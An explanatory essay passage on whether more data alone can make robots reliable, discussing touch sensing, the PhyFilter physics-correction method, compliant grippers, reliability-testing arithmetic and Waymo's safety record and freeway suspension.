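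People have never developed a standard way to record, store and play back touch. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numb, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Figure and Tesla train their humanoids mainly on video, which records none of these sensations.

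Grip force is a hidden variable in video. A hand squeezing an egg gently can look the same as one about to crush it, so more hours of video do not lower the error floor.

The match experiment also supports the other side, because the woman did light the match. She partly made up for the missing sense with her eyes and what she could still feel in the rest of her hand. Some chores also need little touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that folding towels and T-shirts doesn't require strong wrist forces or sensitive fingertips, and that a precision of 1 to 3 cm is enough. Figure's success with towels is therefore compatible with Brooks's view. Xiaomi's shoe task is harder to reconcile with a strong version of that view, because the task depends on contact and recordings from handheld grippers made such a difference.

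His argument would also be much weaker if companies recorded touch. Brooks praises a device from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which a person's hand drives a robot hand fixed alongside it. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the person feels forces at the joints. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a May 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics. Russ Tedrake argued that it would, and reported that his robots began to recover from errors without special programming as the number of demonstrations grew. But he also said that robots need sensors for force, motion and touch, and that large language models are not sufficient by themselves.

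### Physics and feedback in place of data

In August 2026, Jia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning*, argued that robots can cope with unfamiliar conditions without massive datasets. Their method, PhyFilter, corrects a learned model while the robot is running. For a drone, the equation of motion is

mass × acceleration = known forces + f

where f covers everything the known forces leave out, such as wind. A network predicts f, but its prediction is wrong in conditions it never saw. The drone's own motion reveals what f must have been a moment ago, so the method can calculate the network's error, smooth it with a filter and add it to the next prediction:

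corrected f = network's prediction + filtered error

Suppose the filter is first-order, with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. When a steady wind suddenly starts, the correction offsets 63 per cent of the wind's force after 0.2 seconds and 95 per cent after 0.6, even if the network was never trained on wind.

With the method, a four-legged robot that had trained only on simulated flat ground walked over real flagstones, lawn, sand and gravel. The ordinary version collapsed at once on sand and gravel. A drone flying in circles in an unfamiliar wind had 30 per cent less tracking error with the filter than with a learned model alone. A flying robot arm had to pick up a medicine package with a tolerance of 2.5 cm, in winds of up to 5 m/s and with an unmodelled extra mass of 0.3 kg. It succeeded with the filter but failed with a conventional controller and with an unfiltered learned model.

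These experiments show that physics and feedback can replace some of the variety in training data. They don't show that the filter works better than scale, because the paper's main comparisons use policies trained on narrow data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that training on highly varied simulated terrain has produced impressive walking robots. The filter also reacts only after a disturbance has begun to push the robot, so it can't correct for a patch of ice before the robot reaches it. Nor can it restore grip that a tyre has lost.

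Daniela Rus, who also spoke for data in the debate, argued that such methods may not extend to every task, because physics provides clean equations for controlled settings but engineers cannot derive a task like folding laundry from first principles. A drone's motion can be described by a short equation with one unknown force, while a crumpled towel has no comparable equation. Leslie Kaelbling, on the opposing side, warned that without models engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Both can be right, since they have different machines in mind. PhyFilter can also be added to networks that have already been trained, so an advocate of scale could adopt it.

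Sometimes the easiest fix is mechanical. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy trained in simulation with a rigid gripper. When the real table was 6 mm higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 36.7 per cent of attempts. With a gripper that gives slightly on contact, and no new training, it succeeded in 63.3 per cent, and emergency safety stops fell from 53.3 to 16.7 per cent. The percentages are consistent with only 30 attempts per gripper, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Based on Xiaomi's trend, the same cut in failures would take about six times as much data.

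### The arithmetic of reliability

Demonstrating reliability takes many trials. If a robot fails with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 47,000. If each attempt is a ten-minute chore, 30,000 attempts take 5,000 hours, or seven months of continuous work, and a change to the software could mean starting again. Figure's home experiment had 420 trials with pretraining. Even if all had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.7 per cent.

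Reaching that level is harder than proving it. Suppose failures start at the 44 per cent of Figure's home trials and fall as a power law with exponent b. Cutting them by a factor r then takes r^(1/b) times as much data:

| Target failure rate | b = 0.5 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 times | 140 times | 1,600 times |
| 1% | 1,900 times | 300,000 times | 165 million times |
| 0.1% | 190,000 times | 650 million times | 16 trillion times |

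Linear theory gives an exponent of 0.5, and Xiaomi's experiment gives roughly 0.3. The company Figure didn't measure an exponent for its success rate, so no column is a forecast for its robots.

All these figures assume that the failure rate has no floor and that the recipe stays the same. If a missing sensor caused 1 per cent of trials to fail, the bottom row would be out of reach at any exponent. A better recipe would reduce the amount of data needed. At b = 0.3, any change that halves failures has the same effect as using ten times as much data, and at b = 0.2 it has the same effect as using 32 times as much. Improvements such as memory, touch sensors or a softer gripper therefore matter most when extra data reduces failures slowly. Past curves also predict poorly over long periods because companies rarely keep the same recipe for years.

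A robot that notices its failures can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 44 per cent chance of failing, the chance that nine attempts all fail is 0.06 per cent, with no extra data. But the attempts are often not independent. If the robot drops a bottle because it can't tell that the bottle is wet, it will probably drop it again. Some failures, such as a broken glass or a car crash, also allow no second attempt.

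### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis are the strongest evidence that machines with learned parts can be reliable among the public. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September figures. Over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. The reduction was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. With counts that large, chance could shift the percentage by only about three points either way.

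The choice of human benchmark is a larger source of doubt. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but advises caution about the method. But according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the formula above a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better.

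It's hard to say how much of this record comes from data. Waymo's scaling study is evidence that more data and computing power help, but the cars don't rely on learning alone. Goldberg says he has been told that Waymo succeeded by combining learning with conventional engineering. The cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, so they can measure some variables that would otherwise be hidden. Waymo also maps an area in detail before it offers rides there.

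People also help self-driving cars. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups. Customer agents take reports from passengers, a second group can send the cars commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light during a power cut, and gig workers do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks therefore expects the rate of human intervention, which crash statistics don't include, to be the key measure of success for self-driving cars.

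Waymo chooses where its cars drive. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed them on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the company began freeway rides in late 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after people posted videos of its cars driving through traffic cones. It resumed in July with software that it said handled construction zones better. Then three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, and another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else too.

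The suspension is consistent with the 82 per cent figure Waymo published two months earlier, because an average can hide poor performance in rare situations. If one mile in a thousand ran past a freeway closure, and Waymo's cars crashed ten times as often as people there, the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. More of the same driving would add few closures to the training data, whereas a company that deliberately collected or simulated them could learn much faster.

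As far as the reports show, the cars in these incidents steered and braked as intended, and their mistake was entering the closure at all. A more accurate dynamics model would not have prevented that. The July update and about four more months of driving didn't prevent it either, but the order to stay off the freeway ended the risk there immediately.
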